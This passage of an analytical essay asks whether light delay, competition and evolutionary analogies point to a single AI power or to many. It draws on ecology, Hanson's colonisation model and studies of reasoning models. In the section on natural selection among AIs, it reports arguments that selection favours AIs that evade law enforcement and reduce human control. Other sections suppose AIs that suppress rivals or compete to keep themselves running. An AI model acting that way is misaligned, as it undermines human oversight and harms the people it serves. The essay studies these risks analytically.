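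Forethought's *Space Debris and Launch Denial* (2025) examines whether filling low Earth orbit with debris could stop others from leaving Earth. A rocket crosses the most crowded region in only about eight minutes, and at present roughly one launch in two million would suffer a mission-ending collision. Even if a runaway chain of satellite collisions made orbit 500,000 times more dangerous, about 78% of launches would get through.

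Deliberately releasing fine debris could be more effective. Under Forethought's worst-case formula, which assumes every hit destroys the rocket, 4,000 tonnes of particles a millimetre wide would stop about half of all launches. But rockets could carry shields, and the air would gradually slow the particles until they fell to Earth, so the attacker would have to keep replacing them. Launching thousands of tonnes of debris in secret would also be hard. *Could space debris block access to outer space?*, a shorter version of the study, adds that much better methods of blocking launches may exist. For example, a power with overwhelming military superiority might shoot down its rivals' rockets.

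### How quickly could one power fill the universe?

Armstrong and Sandberg estimate how long it would take to launch the settlement of every galaxy within reach. Their plan starts with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury. Machines use the power to mine the planet, turn half its material into more solar collectors and put them in orbit around the Sun. The new collectors send power back, which speeds up the mining. If each batch of material takes five years to process, the machines dismantle Mercury in 31 years and mine most of its mass in the last four.

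The finished swarm would power the launches. Each probe would weigh 15 tonnes, including its fusion rocket, and carry a 30-gram machine that could copy itself from local material. Sending two probes at 80% of light speed to each of 760 million galaxies would take six hours of the swarm's energy output. On arrival, the machines would build their own swarms and send probes to the surrounding stars.

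The six-hour estimate depends heavily on the size of the payload. If the self-copying machine weighed 500 tonnes, the launches would take 11,400 years. Armstrong and Sandberg say the weakest parts of the plan are their assumptions about rocket efficiency and dust between galaxies. They allow 40 probes per galaxy at 99% of light speed, the fastest they consider, because most would hit dust on the longest journeys. If there were ten times as much dangerous dust, the most distant galaxies would each need about 700 trillion probes.

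A power could want to do this even if it had no use for other galaxies. Armstrong and Sandberg suggest that it might send "police probes" everywhere to stop its own dissidents from settling there first. It would have to act early, because if dissidents fled fast enough, the expansion of the universe could put them permanently out of reach.

The power would also have to prevent nearly every unauthorised launch. Launching one of the 15-tonne probes takes about as much energy as the world now uses in three years, but a group that controlled a millionth of the completed swarm could launch one every 14 seconds. A singleton could therefore control launches most easily before its subjects had a swarm to share.

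### Hanson's race to the frontier

If nobody controls launches, many groups might race to settle space. *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson, 1998) models colonies that have different values and are free to act on them. Each colony lands at an "oasis" such as a star, grows, and sends out "seeds" to found more colonies. Whoever lands first owns the oasis, and Hanson ignores differences in the resources needed to defend it.

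Suppose, using Tegmark's figures, that a colony's seeds take 20 years to travel ten light years, and each new colony spends ten years building before it sends out more. The colonies then spread at an average of a third of the speed of light. If another group needs only five years to build, it advances at 40% of light speed. After 3,000 years it is 200 light years ahead and has already taken the best sites in the slower group's path.

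Over many generations, the colonists who could sustain the highest average speed would come to occupy the front. Colonies that stopped to make art or build universities would fall behind. So would colonies that sent out seeds too soon, because they could not make enough of them. In Hanson's model, only one of a colony's seeds survives on average at the leading edge. If more than one survived, some colonists could give up the extra growth to move faster and become the new leading edge.

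The model therefore predicts very little variety in how colonies at the frontier behave. All seeds launched from one region at one time have the same speed, durability and target region. The colonies would have no common authority and could differ in anything that did not slow them down, such as language. But selection would have given them similar goals without anyone choosing those goals.

Hanson predicts few stragglers in the quieter regions behind the front, and he expects any who kept their ancestors' goals to hurry to catch up. Colonists in a hurry would leave behind resources that took too long to exploit, as a forest fire burns kindling but leaves thick trunks. A slower wave of colonists with different preferences could use what remained. If that wave started from the same place at less than 79% of the first wave's speed, it would reach less than half the volume. Hanson does not model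 these later waves in detail, so his paper gives little indication of how diverse the settled regions would eventually become.

The result depends on having many generations. Armstrong and Sandberg note that probes could fly directly to distant stars and galaxies, so two or three generations might be enough to reach everything. Crossing the galaxy in ten-light-year steps would take about 10,000 generations. If each generation had a 1% chance of changing its goals, the original goals would have a 97% chance of surviving three generations and almost no chance of surviving 10,000. *Space races*, a paper that builds on the long-range model, cautions that the model does not use the fastest strategy, so competition within a civilisation might lead to different behaviour.

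Colonists' choices also depend on what happened before they left, so neither model describes every possible future. Hanson (2008) argues in *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* that the mix of careful and reckless colonists will depend on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era. A singleton that controlled launches could send out only colonists who agreed to travel slowly and leave resources untouched. But if a single fast group escaped, it could reach the distant stars first.

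## Do the conditions that let species coexist hold for AI systems?

Hanson expects competition to leave very little variety among colonists at the frontier of space. On Earth, however, thousands of species compete and many survive. Some of ecologists' explanations for this depend on distance, so they offer a way to check whether light delay could keep AI systems diverse.

### Competitive exclusion

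Competitive exclusion is the rule that two species limited by the same resource in the same way cannot coexist indefinitely. Ecologists often illustrate it with the Lotka–Volterra equations. If *N*₁ and *N*₂ are the sizes of two populations, a simple version gives their growth rates per head as

species 1: *r*₁ (1 − (*N*₁ + α*N*₂) / *K*₁)

species 2: *r*₂ (1 − (*N*₂ + α*N*₁) / *K*₂)

Here *r* is how fast a species grows when there is plenty of room, and *K* is how many of its members the habitat could support if it lived there alone. The overlap α is how strongly a member of the other species competes, compared with a member of the same species. It is 1 if both species use the same resources in the same way, and 0 if they do not compete.

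Suppose the habitat could support 110 of species 1 or 100 of species 2, and α is 1. Once the combined population passes 100, species 2 shrinks, while species 1 keeps growing until it reaches 110 and species 2 is gone.

If α is 0.5 instead, the populations settle at 80 and 60. Species 2 can now recover if it becomes rare, because 110 members of species 1 compete with it only as strongly as 55 of its own members would.

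For AI systems, the resource might be computing hardware or paying customers. Two systems that do the same jobs on the same chips have an α close to 1, so the cheaper one should eventually replace the other.

### How different do competitors have to be?

The ecologist Peter Chesson found that differences between species in what they need must outweigh differences in how well they compete. Song, Barabás and Saavedra (2019), in *On the consequences of the interdependence of stabilizing and equalizing mechanisms*, set out the condition for two species. In the equations above, it becomes

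α < *K*₁ / *K*₂ < 1 / α

With an overlap of 0.5, the stronger species can be up to twice as good a competitor without eliminating the weaker one. With an overlap of 0.9, the weaker species can survive only if the stronger one's advantage is at most about 11%.

A small gap in ability is therefore not enough by itself for stable coexistence. *Mechanisms of maintenance of species diversity* (2000) distinguishes stable coexistence from the unstable kind, in which diversity slowly declines. If two species overlap completely and are exactly equal, chance will eventually eliminate one of them. The close scores of the leading AI models in late 2026 are a similar equality. An OpenAI model led in mathematics while an Anthropic model led in software engineering, and these different strengths are better evidence that the models could coexist. But a company can train its next model to do what its rival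 does well, which would increase the overlap.

Specialising can also backfire, because overlap and competitive ability usually change together, as Song and colleagues show. Suppose the overlap is 0.9 and the two species have the original *K* values of 110 and 100. The weaker one just survives, since the ratio of 1.1 is below the limit of 1.11. If it specialises, the overlap might fall to 0.6, but its *K* might also fall, to 60. The ratio then rises to 1.83, above the new limit of 1.67, and the specialist dies out. An AI company that served only hospitals could fail in the same way if the market was too small to pay for training its models.

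### Three strains that beat one another

In 2002, the biologist Benjamin Kerr and his colleagues tested whether distance could preserve diversity among three strains of the bacterium *E. coli*. One strain makes a toxin that kills a sensitive strain. The sensitive strain outgrows a resistant one, because the mutations that block the toxin also make it harder to absorb nutrients. The resistant strain outgrows the toxin-maker, because carrying the toxin genes slows the toxin-maker's growth. Each strain therefore beats one rival and loses to the other, as in rock–paper–scissors.

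Kerr's team grew all three together on plates of jelly. Every day they pressed each plate onto velvet and then pressed a fresh plate onto the same velvet, which preserved the pattern of the colonies. After a week, or about 66 generations, all three strains were still common. Each strain's patches spread into those of one other strain and shrank where they met the third.

In shaken flasks, only the resistant strain remained at detectable levels. The toxin-makers, now spread throughout the liquid, wiped out the sensitive bacteria, which had been holding back the resistant strain. *Spatial structure*, a review of research on microbes, adds that toxin-makers gain less in a mixed culture because other strains also benefit from the killing. To check whether mixing was the cause, the team also pressed some plates onto the velvet several times at different angles. These plates lost diversity much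 as the flasks did.

AI systems could form a similar cycle. Suppose one AI takes over unprotected computers, a second puts no resources into security, and a third is secure but needs more resources to run. The attacker defeats the unprotected AI, the unprotected AI outcompetes the secure one, and the secure AI outcompetes the attacker, which wastes effort on failed break-ins. On a worldwide network, the attacker could reach every unprotected computer almost at once, just as the toxin-makers reached their victims throughout the flask. Such cycles also seem to be uncommon in nature, which *Why is cyclic dominance so rare?* tries to explain.

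### How much movement ends diversity?

Reichenbach, Mobilia and Frey (2007), in *Mobility promotes and jeopardizes biodiversity in rock-paper-scissors games*, simulated three species with this kind of cycle on a grid. Individuals competed only with their neighbours, but they could swap places or move into empty squares. When they moved slowly, all three species survived and formed moving spiral waves. Faster movement made the spirals larger, and once the spirals outgrew the grid, two species died out. Each species was equally likely to be the survivor.

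Diversity was lost when an individual typically explored more than about 0.045% of the whole area in one generation. For *E. coli* on a 10-centimetre plate, that is about 500 square micrometres per second. Reichenbach and colleagues note that the bacteria can explore twice that much per second swimming through very soft jelly, so three swimming strains should lose their diversity.

Light delay resembles slow movement because both limit how far a change can spread before conditions elsewhere have changed, so the simulations allow a rough comparison. The wave speeds Reichenbach and colleagues report imply that diversity collapses when a wave can cross the grid in fewer than about 75 generations. For AI systems, a "generation" would be the time one design needs to displace another at a single site. A signal takes about 0.1 seconds to reach the far side of the Earth through fibre, so for diversity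 to survive, each displacement would have to take less than about 1.3 milliseconds. The limit would be about seven minutes inside Neptune's orbit and about 1,300 years across the galaxy.

The comparison with bacteria overstates how easily AI systems would stay diverse, because slow-moving bacteria meet only their neighbours, while an AI can send a message directly to any computer on the network. Delay postpones contact between distant AIs, but their messages still arrive complete, so it does not reduce how much they can eventually copy from each other.

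### How often would new designs have to appear?

Delay might also preserve variety without a cycle, if new designs appeared so often that none had time to spread everywhere. Suppose useful designs arise at random places at a rate *U* per unit of area, and each spreads outward at speed *v*. Spreading a distance *L* takes a time *L*/*v*. During that time, the number of competing designs that arise within an area of about *L*² is

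*U* × *L*² × *L*/*v*

When this number reaches one, a design typically meets a competitor. Uniform patches should therefore have a width of about

*L* = (*v*/*U*)^(1/3)

Martens and Hallatschek (2011), in *Interfering Waves of Adaptation Promote Spatial Mixing*, derived the same relationship for helpful mutations spreading through microbes on a surface. They count only mutations that survive the early period when chance could eliminate them, so for AI, *U* should include only designs that others would adopt. They estimate that the patches are 4 to 800 cells wide, much smaller than most colonies.

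The figures for AI below are a rough extension of this formula and do not come from Martens and Hallatschek. About five patches, each 10,000 kilometres wide, would cover the Earth's surface. Signals in fibre travel 200,000 kilometres per second, so patches this size would require *U* to be 0.0000002 designs per square kilometre per second, or about 100 widely adopted designs per second over the whole Earth.

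Fewer designs would be enough if each site needed time to test and install a new one. The table covers the case where the designer sends each new design to every site at once, so each site waits for the signal's travel time plus the adoption time.

| Adoption time at each site | New designs needed worldwide | Share of the wait due to signal travel |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 a second | all of it |
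| 1 second | 5 a second | 1 part in 21 |
| 1 hour | 5 an hour | 1 part in 72,000 |
| 1 day | 5 a day | 1 part in 1.7 million |
| 3 months | 20 a year | 1 part in 160 million |

Twenty new designs a year is plausible. But if adoption takes three months, that delay would maintain variety even if signals were instantaneous. There would also be no reason to expect different designs to occupy separate regions, since adoption would take almost exactly as long at a site next door as at one on another continent.

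Faster thought would do less to keep AI systems diverse than Cannell's argument suggests. Suppose people now produce 50 widely adopted designs a year, and faster minds increase that number in proportion to their speed. Even if designs were adopted instantly on arrival, a million-fold speed-up would give patches of a single design about 40,000 kilometres wide, so one design could usually cover the Earth before another appeared. A billion-fold speed-up would give patches 4,000 kilometres wide. For every region 50 kilometres wide to have its own design, the world would need about 800 million new designs every second.

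Light-speed delay alone could sustain variety among AI systems around different stars. A design from Earth takes 4.25 years to reach Proxima Centauri, and a colony there could easily develop several of its own in that time. Mars is on average 12.5 light-minutes away, so a colony there would need a successful new design about every 12 minutes for delay alone to sustain variety.

### Would the patches last?

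Boundaries between patches do not last forever, because migration gradually mixes the patches, as Ralph and Coop (2010) find in *Parallel adaptation*. The patchwork forms when different mutations solve the same problem equally well and having two of them brings no extra benefit. Where the spreading mutations meet, neither can advance quickly into the other's territory, so the patchwork looks stable. Electrical plugs are a human example, since few countries would gain enough from another country's design to replace every socket.

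If some designs are better than others, the boundaries between them keep moving. Martens and Hallatschek find that variants keep competing until one has taken over the whole habitat, although new ones have arisen by then. Distance can make this very slow. *Clonal interference and Muller's ratchet in spatial habitats* (Otwinowski and Krug, 2013) models organisms in a ring that compete only with their neighbours. By its formula, a mutation with a 5% advantage would need about 400,000 generations to take over a ring of 10,000 organisms. If every organism competed with all the others, the mutation would need only a few hundred.

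Even occasional mixing can undo much of this effect. *The Impact of Spatial Structure on Viral Genomic Diversity* describes an experiment in which viruses adapted to heat on plates. Researchers found about three times as many genetic changes across a plate when they preserved the viruses' positions between rounds of growth as when they mixed the viruses. Occasional mixing let successful viruses spread across the entire plate.

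Long jumps also change where variety is found. In simulations in *Spatial soft sweeps* (Paulose, Hermisson and Hallatschek, 2019), variants that spread only over short distances formed solid blocks. When some offspring travelled much further, each variant had a core surrounded by scattered patches. One small region contained six of the ten variants when long jumps were allowed, but only one when they were not. AI designs that spread over the internet would probably be mixed in this way, with several in the same city.

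### What AIs can do that bacteria cannot

When one bacterial strain displaces another, the losing strain's design disappears with it, but an AI company can copy its rival's design and stay in business. Copying therefore makes designs more alike while helping their owners stay independent. The world could end up with one dominant design used by dozens of powers, so counting designs would be a poor way to tell whether a singleton had formed.

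AIs could also combine the best parts of several designs. Bacteria sometimes exchange genes, but AI developers can choose what to exchange and test the result before using it. Martens and Hallatschek show the value of such exchanges. Without them, most helpful mutations in a large habitat are lost because they arise in different individuals and compete, and making the habitat bigger no longer speeds up adaptation. Exchanging genes reduces this loss, and so does movement. In one simulation, allowing a long jump only about once every 1,000 generations made adaptation five times as fast. AI developers who shared discoveries across long distances would improve faster than those who did not, so competition would push developers to overcome the separation that had kept their systems different.

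Planning ahead could preserve diversity instead. Even in a shaken flask, a toxin-maker that understood the cycle would spare some sensitive bacteria, because they hold back the resistant strain that threatens it. An AI might protect a weak rival for a similar reason, as in a coalition against the leader.

But an AI that plans ahead can suppress newcomers. The species in the coexistence example survive because each can recover when it is rare. An established AI could reverse that advantage by watching for new competitors and buying them, cutting off their supply of chips or deleting them while they were still small. Chesson's condition would then be a poor guide, because newcomers would face much stronger opposition than competition for resources alone would cause.

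Rivals might also have a reason to stay different. In *A Self-Organized Tower of Babel*, Noronha and Kaneko (2025) simulate agents that benefit from sharing a "language" with their neighbours but lose out if it resembles everyone else's. Communities with different languages form and coexist, and new ones emerge at their boundaries. AIs might behave similarly if a shared code helped allies work together but made them easier for outsiders to attack. For example, a flaw in a widely used program could expose every AI that ran it. This incentive to differ would apply even to AIs running in the same building.

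### Natural selection among AIs

Competition could change AIs' goals as well as their number. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) argues that natural selection can occur outside biology, wherever versions vary, later versions keep earlier traits, and some traits spread more successfully than others. AI systems can meet these conditions when developers build many versions and copy the most successful.

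Hendrycks expects selection to favour selfish AIs, meaning those that spread their own influence at people's expense. Suppose one company tells its AI never to break the law, and another tells its AI not to get caught. The second AI has more options, so it will tend to outperform the first if enforcement is weak. Companies that use such AIs grow, and others copy them. An AI can be selfish in this sense without intending to be. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) gives the example of AIs that help people build successors that are more intelligent but happen to be harder to understand, which reduces human control.

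Distance would do little to prevent this if AIs everywhere faced the same pressures. Ralph and Coop note that at least three groups of herders independently evolved the ability to digest milk as adults. Distance let the groups acquire different mutations for the same ability. Separate AI societies might likewise develop different technology but the same desire for power, like Hanson's space colonists, and could still fight over resources.

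The speed of this process depends on the length of a generation. A design with a 1% advantage per generation needs about 1,400 generations to grow from one in a million to half the population. That would take 350 years if each generation took three months, but only 58 days if each took an hour. Hendrycks imagines AIs modifying themselves hundreds or thousands of times an hour. Even if code can change that often, the speed of selection also depends on how long the results take to appear. If a company needs a month to tell whether a more ruthless AI earns more money, changing the AI every second would not speed up that kind of selection.

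People can also influence which traits succeed. Customers might avoid AIs that deceive them, and governments could fine companies enough to make lawbreaking unprofitable. Hendrycks proposes designing AIs' motivations carefully, limiting what they can do, and creating institutions that reward cooperation. These measures would have to cover nearly all competitors, because an AI not subject to them could gain an advantage over the rest.

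### Experiments with populations of AI models

*Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use*, a 2026 study, simulates authors who write with language models that in turn learn from them. When the models were not personalised, a measure of the variety in the authors' language fell from about 0.175 to 0.057. With full personalisation, it dipped at first, then recovered to 0.171. The recovery follows largely from the study's assumption that each fully personalised model moves towards its own author's preferences, but it shows how variety could survive with no distance between users.

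Variety can also make a group of models more reliable. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) reports an experiment in which groups of models were repeatedly retrained on text the models had generated, which tends to make models worse as errors build up. The total amount of data was fixed, so larger groups started with weaker models, but their performance held up better. After ten rounds, groups of four did best overall. The best group size rose with larger models and more data.

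Competition will not necessarily preserve differences between models, even if those differences benefit the whole group. Each company might do better by copying the strongest model, even if everyone would eventually suffer from relying on it. A single developer that owned all four models would have a clearer reason to keep them different, because it would bear the whole loss if they all deteriorated together.

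## Do the nested levels of living things point to one authority or many?

Competition can keep species apart or eliminate them, but evolution has also joined separate organisms into larger ones. Cells became parts of bodies, and some insects became parts of colonies. AI systems might combine in a similar way, and these biological cases give some idea of whether the result would be one power or many.

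### Major evolutionary transitions

In 1995, the biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry listed eight "major transitions" in the history of life. *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life* explains that in a typical transition, things that once reproduced independently could then do so only as parts of a larger unit. The complex cells of plants and animals, for example, probably began when a bacterium came to live inside another microbe.

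Many-celled bodies and insect colonies are the best-understood cases, according to Bourke (2023), in *Conflict and conflict resolution in the major transitions*. Most cells in a body never produce a new body, and most ants in a colony are workers that raise the queen's young. Evolution can favour this sacrifice because relatives carry copies of the same genes. An animal passes on more of its genes by helping than by reproducing if

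*b* × *r*_sib > *c* × *r*_off

where *b* is the number of extra siblings it raises, *c* is the number of offspring it gives up, and *r* is its relatedness to each. The cells of a body descend from one cell, so they are clones and both values of *r* are 1. In a family with the same two parents throughout, both average 0.5. Either way, helping pays if *b* is greater than *c*.

Families still have a source of conflict that clones lack. Suppose a queen dies and any of her daughters could replace her. With ordinary two-parent inheritance, a daughter has a relatedness of 0.5 to her own offspring but only 0.25 to a sister's, so each does better by becoming queen herself. A cell in a clone has a relatedness of 1 to every other cell's offspring, so it has no such reason to compete. The biologist Jacobus Boomsma argues that conflict mattered little at the origin of either bodies or colonies. Bourke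 agrees about bodies but thinks colonies had to deal with conflict over replacing the queen.

Copies of one AI look more like clones than like sisters, but they share interests only if their goals refer to the same outcome. Two copies that both try to increase one company's profits have the same goal. If each copy instead tries to keep itself running, they may compete for the last working computer, even though their code is identical.

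### How bodies and colonies limit cheating

In many ants, bees and wasps, workers can lay unfertilised eggs that develop into males. A worker has a relatedness of 0.5 to her own son and 0.25 to the queen's son. If the queen has mated with ten males, the worker's relatedness to another worker's son averages only 0.15. She therefore gains both by laying her own eggs and by destroying those of other workers. When all the workers destroy each other's eggs, few of those eggs survive. Biologists call this worker policing. It works without a ruler and resembles the self-enforcing moral code that Bostrom counts as a possible singleton.

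Bodies and colonies also restrict which members can reproduce. A mutant skin cell may multiply, but its descendants normally die with the body, because only eggs and sperm contribute to the next generation. Each new body starts from a single cell, so its cells begin as clones again. An AI developer could do something similar by making every new copy from a protected original rather than from a copy already in use.

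These defences sometimes fail. *Cancer across the tree of life* (Aktipis, Boddy and colleagues, 2015) describes cancer as cheating on the cooperation that bodies depend on. Healthy cells limit their own division, die when they should, do specialised jobs, share resources and maintain their surroundings. Cancer cells break some or all of these rules. This happens without intent, because a mutation that makes a cell divide faster leaves more copies of itself inside the body.

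Much of the body's protection is local. Machinery inside a damaged cell can stop it dividing or make it destroy itself without a signal from the brain, so slow signalling does little to weaken this defence. A mutation can disable the machinery, so bodies have several overlapping checks. If each check failed independently in one cell in a million, about 30 of the body's 30 trillion cells would lack two particular checks, but the chance that any cell also lacked a third would be only 0.003%. Extra checks would protect copies of one AI less if a single flaw could disable every check.

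Larger animals do not necessarily get more cancer. Whales and elephants get less than their number of cells would suggest, presumably because they have better defences. Rates also vary widely between species. Aktipis and colleagues report that more than 380 post-mortem examinations of naked mole rats found no malignant tumours, while a cancer of the blood cells has affected up to 95% of softshell clams in some populations. A singleton with more parts would therefore not necessarily face more revolts, if its defences improved as it grew.

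### Simon's watchmakers

The economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon gave a different reason for nested levels. In *The architecture of complexity* (Simon, 1962), two watchmakers, Tempus and Hora, build watches with 1,000 parts each. Whenever the phone rings, the piece being assembled falls apart. Tempus adds parts one by one until the watch is finished. Hora makes stable pieces of ten parts, joins ten of those into a larger piece, and joins ten of the larger pieces into a watch.

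If the chance of an interruption at each step is *p*, the average number of steps needed to assemble *k* parts is

*T* × (*T*^*k* − 1) / (*T* − 1), where *T* = 1 / (1 − *p*)

With *p* at 1%, Tempus needs about 2.3 million steps per watch. Hora needs about 10.6 steps for each of 111 small assemblies, or 1,174 in total. Simon put Hora's advantage at about 4,000 times, but Saltzer (1996) corrected this to 1,973 in *Suggestions for classroom discussion*.

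The example explains why complex systems often consist of smaller systems that can survive alone. If an attempt to form a world government failed, for instance, the member states would still exist and could try again. But Hora's method works just as well for someone who stops at pieces of 100 parts, so it gives no reason to expect the last few pieces ever to be joined.

Simon called many systems of this kind "near-decomposable". Their parts interact strongly and quickly within each subsystem, but weakly and slowly between subsystems. Suppose AIs at several sites learn from one another, so that differences within a site halve every day and differences between sites halve every 100 days. After ten days, the differences within each site have fallen to 0.1% of their original size, while those between sites are still at 93%. After 1,000 days, the differences between sites have also fallen to 0.1%.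 Subsystems can therefore stay different for a while, but not permanently unless new differences keep appearing.

### How delay would create levels among AIs

Computers tend to cluster in buildings, on planets and, perhaps one day, around stars. Light delay increases sharply from each level to the next.

| Level | Longest one-way delay | Compared with the level below |
|---|---|---|
| A building 300 metres wide | 1 microsecond | – |
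| The Earth's surface | 67 milliseconds | 67,000 times |
| The solar system out to Neptune | 8.3 hours | 450,000 times |
| The Sun and Proxima Centauri | 4.25 years | 4,500 times |

AIs that often needed quick answers from one another would form groups within these levels, much like the parts of Sandberg's layered mind, though the groups could have different owners. The gaps between computers matter as much as the delays, because if computers were spread evenly through space, delay would rise smoothly with distance and there would be no natural boundary between groups.

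Delay would slow contact between groups, but that contact could still have a strong effect, since one message could carry the complete design of a better AI. The philosopher Paul Cilliers raises a similar problem in his introduction to a reprint of Simon's paper. He finds near-decomposability "a little optimistic", because connections that cut across the levels can have effects that are hard to predict.

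### Do slow levels control fast ones?

Ecologists have developed Simon's idea into hierarchy theory. Wu (2013), in *Hierarchy Theory*, explains that higher levels tend to be larger and slower than lower ones. The slower levels constrain the faster ones. In a forest, for example, trees that take decades to grow determine how much light a seedling gets each day, but one seedling's poor growth on a given day has almost no effect on the forest.

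By analogy, a slow authority over the whole solar system might constrain fast AIs on each planet. But a constraint doesn't have to come from an authority. Climate limits which trees can grow in a place, but it has no goals and can't respond to a tree that breaks the pattern. *Hierarchy Theory*, an entry by the systems science society ISSS, lists several ways one level can be above another, such as constraining it, containing it or changing more slowly. These often go together, but sometimes only one or a few apply.

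A slow level may also miss brief events. If a distant centre saw only a settlement's average power supply for the year, thieves who took all the power for an hour would lower that average by about 0.01%. Influence can also run upwards. *Scaffolding layered control architectures through constraint closure* argues that fast processes can constrain slower ones. For example, a local AI could build a city in a month that a distant government then had to plan around for centuries.

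Internet names form a hierarchy with real authority. In Saltzer's account, the organisation at the top created "edu" and delegated it to someone who created "mit". That person delegated "mit" in turn, until someone in one laboratory could name a computer "ginger.lcs.mit.edu" without asking anybody. No other computer would have the same full name, because each person controlled a different ending. An authority could divide up asteroids in the same way, so that their users seldom had to wait for its permission.

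### The case for a plural intelligence explosion

Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, use the major transitions to argue against the idea of a single, enormous machine mind. They think earlier leaps in intelligence came from new kinds of social group, not from better individual brains. Primate intelligence grew with the size of social groups. Language let people build on knowledge that no individual could work out alone. Writing, law and bureaucracy then let institutions coordinate for longer than any member's lifetime. A Sumerian scribe, for example, could keep the grain accounts without understanding their role in the economy.

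Evans and colleagues expect AI to continue this sequence. An agent with a hard problem could make copies of itself, give each a different task and combine their results. A copy that got stuck could create its own group. Billions of people would work with agents that might eventually number in the trillions, and intelligence would grow "like a city". Evans and colleagues also want AIs with different values to check one another. For example, a labour department's AI might audit a company's hiring software. But this is a proposal for how people should organise AI, so it gives little evidence of what will happen if they don't.

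Their main experimental evidence comes from a study of debate inside AI models, which shares two of its authors with the essay.

### Debate inside reasoning models

Reasoning models write out a long chain of thought before they answer. In *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) gave 8,262 problems to two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, and to ordinary models built from the same bases. They then used another AI model to count how often each chain of thought contained questions followed by answers, changes of perspective, conflicts between views or attempts to reconcile them.

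DeepSeek-R1 was about 35 percentage points more likely than its ordinary counterpart to ask and answer questions, and 21 points more likely to change perspective, after allowing for the length of the text. For QwQ-32B, the differences were 46 and 38 points. The judging model also identified separate "voices", including five in one chemistry problem. One of the five was a sceptic that kept rechecking assumptions.

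Kim and colleagues tested whether the judging model could do this reliably by having it read 1,196 human debates with the speakers' names removed. It matched words to the right speaker 82% of the time when there were two speakers and 69% when there were four. So it can tell real speakers apart fairly well, but the test can't show that a chain of thought contains separate speakers.

Another experiment tested for cause and effect in a smaller model, which attempted 1,024 puzzles that required combining given numbers to reach a target, such as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4 = 32. When the researchers strengthened a pattern in the model's internal activity associated with expressions of surprise, such as "Oh!", accuracy rose from 27.1% to 54.8%, and the model questioned itself and checked its work more often. Most of this gain seems specific to surprise, because strengthening a random conversational pattern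 beat strengthening a random non-conversational one by only about four percentage points.

Kim and colleagues also trained a small model on the puzzles, rewarding it only for correct answers and the required format. Its accuracy rose from almost zero to about 58%, and it questioned and contradicted itself more often, although it wasn't directly rewarded for doing so. Models first trained on dialogues learned faster than those first trained on monologues about the same problems. After 40 rounds of training, one base model scored 38% if it had started with dialogues and 28% if it had started with monologues. Another scored 40% and 18%, respectively, after 150 rounds.

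These results are good evidence that arguing with itself can help a small model solve puzzles. Evans and colleagues go further and say that conversational structure "causally accounts" for the leading reasoning models' advantage on hard problems. For the large models, however, the study found only a statistical association and did not test for causation by changing their internal activity.

### Many parts do not mean many powers

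The voices in a reasoning model all use the same parameters and work towards one answer. Kim and colleagues take no side on whether they are a simulated group or one mind simulating a group. The distinction makes little difference to the question of power, because a company that owned a model with a thousand voices would still be one company and could delete them all at once. If debate improves thinking, a powerful AI would also have one less reason to tolerate rivals, since it could generate the disagreement it needed internally.

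The major transitions in evolution have a similar problem as evidence for a plural future, because many parts can act as one individual. A human body does so with about 30 trillion cells, and Bostrom's definition allows a singleton to be just as varied inside.

Human societies show lasting plurality better than the biological cases do, but they are a weaker example of a major transition. Maynard Smith and Szathmáry included them in their original list, and critics have objected that people did not merge into a higher-level individual as cells did. Carmel, Shavit and colleagues (2023), in *Human socio-cultural evolution in light of evolutionary transitions*, describe the idea that society might come to dominate its members as an organism dominates its cells, and call the questions it raises controversial. Evans and colleagues therefore take the pattern of transitions from biology and the plurality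 from human history, and these two kinds of evidence do not fit together well.

But the transitions do not point to a singleton either. Complex multicellular life evolved independently at least seven times, and none of those lineages absorbed the others. *Viruses and mobile elements as drivers of evolutionary transitions* notes that simpler forms of life still exist alongside more complex ones. The transitions produced larger units that still had rivals, as did the historical trend towards larger states.

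Those rivals may also have been necessary. Bodies evolved defences against cancer because animals that died of it young left fewer descendants. A singleton would have no competitors of its own kind, so this process could not improve its defences. The singleton would have to design them in advance or test them on small parts of itself.

Ecosystems have nested levels without being individuals. *The Entropy of Entropy* contrasts an organism, whose parts must adapt to a common time scale, with an ecosystem, whose plants, plant-eaters and predators each have their own. No agent decides how large each population should be. When hunters killed most of the sea otters along parts of the Pacific coast, sea urchins multiplied and ate the kelp forests. An ecosystem can be stable for a long time, but nobody planned that stability or is responsible for restoring it. A multipolar world without a common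 authority could be stable in the same way.

### Which comparison fits which kind of unity?

A body is a good model of shared goals with little central command. The brain directs movement, but whether a cell divides or dies is mostly decided locally. An insect colony has even less central command, because workers enforce its rules on one another.

| Comparison | One mind? | One set of goals? | One authority? |
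|---|---|---|---|
| Many-celled body | No, since most cells take no part in thinking | Yes, except for mutant cells | Only for some decisions |
| Insect colony | No | Partly | No ruler, but members enforce common rules |
| Debate inside a reasoning model | Yes | Yes, the voices seek one answer | Yes, whoever controls the model |
| Internet names | No | No | Yes, but only over names |
| Near-decomposable system | Only within its fast parts | Possible | Possible |
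| Ecosystem | No | No | No |

Light delay would make a civilisation spread over several planets near-decomposable. It might work much like a body if its AIs were copies with the same goals and could police one another locally. If they had different goals and no common rules, it would be closer to an ecosystem, even if all had descended from one AI.

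## Which outcome would be safer for humanity?

An ecosystem can last for millions of years while many of its species die out, so a stable world of AIs would not necessarily be safe for people. Whether people would be safer under one power or among several depends partly on how many AIs are aligned, meaning their goals fit what people want.

### The case for a singleton

*Multipolar AI is Underrated*, an essay from the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that funds work on new technologies, argues for taking a world of many powers more seriously. It also lists reasons to fear such a world. If AI makes biological weapons easy to design, the least careful group determines everyone's risk. Suppose a thousand groups could each cause a global catastrophe, and each has a 0.1% chance of doing so in a given year. The chance that at least one does is 63% a year. A singleton could stop nearly all of these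 groups from getting the technology.

A singleton could also end arms races. Several AI companies might all prefer to spend six more months on safety tests, but any company that waits alone loses customers to the others. A singleton could make them all wait. In space, it could prevent the wasteful race that Hanson expects among colonists.

Competition might also favour AIs that put power first, as Hendrycks argues. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that this could be disastrous even if the AIs are aligned. A singleton has no rivals of its own kind, so it could spend resources on people without losing its position.

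### The case against a singleton

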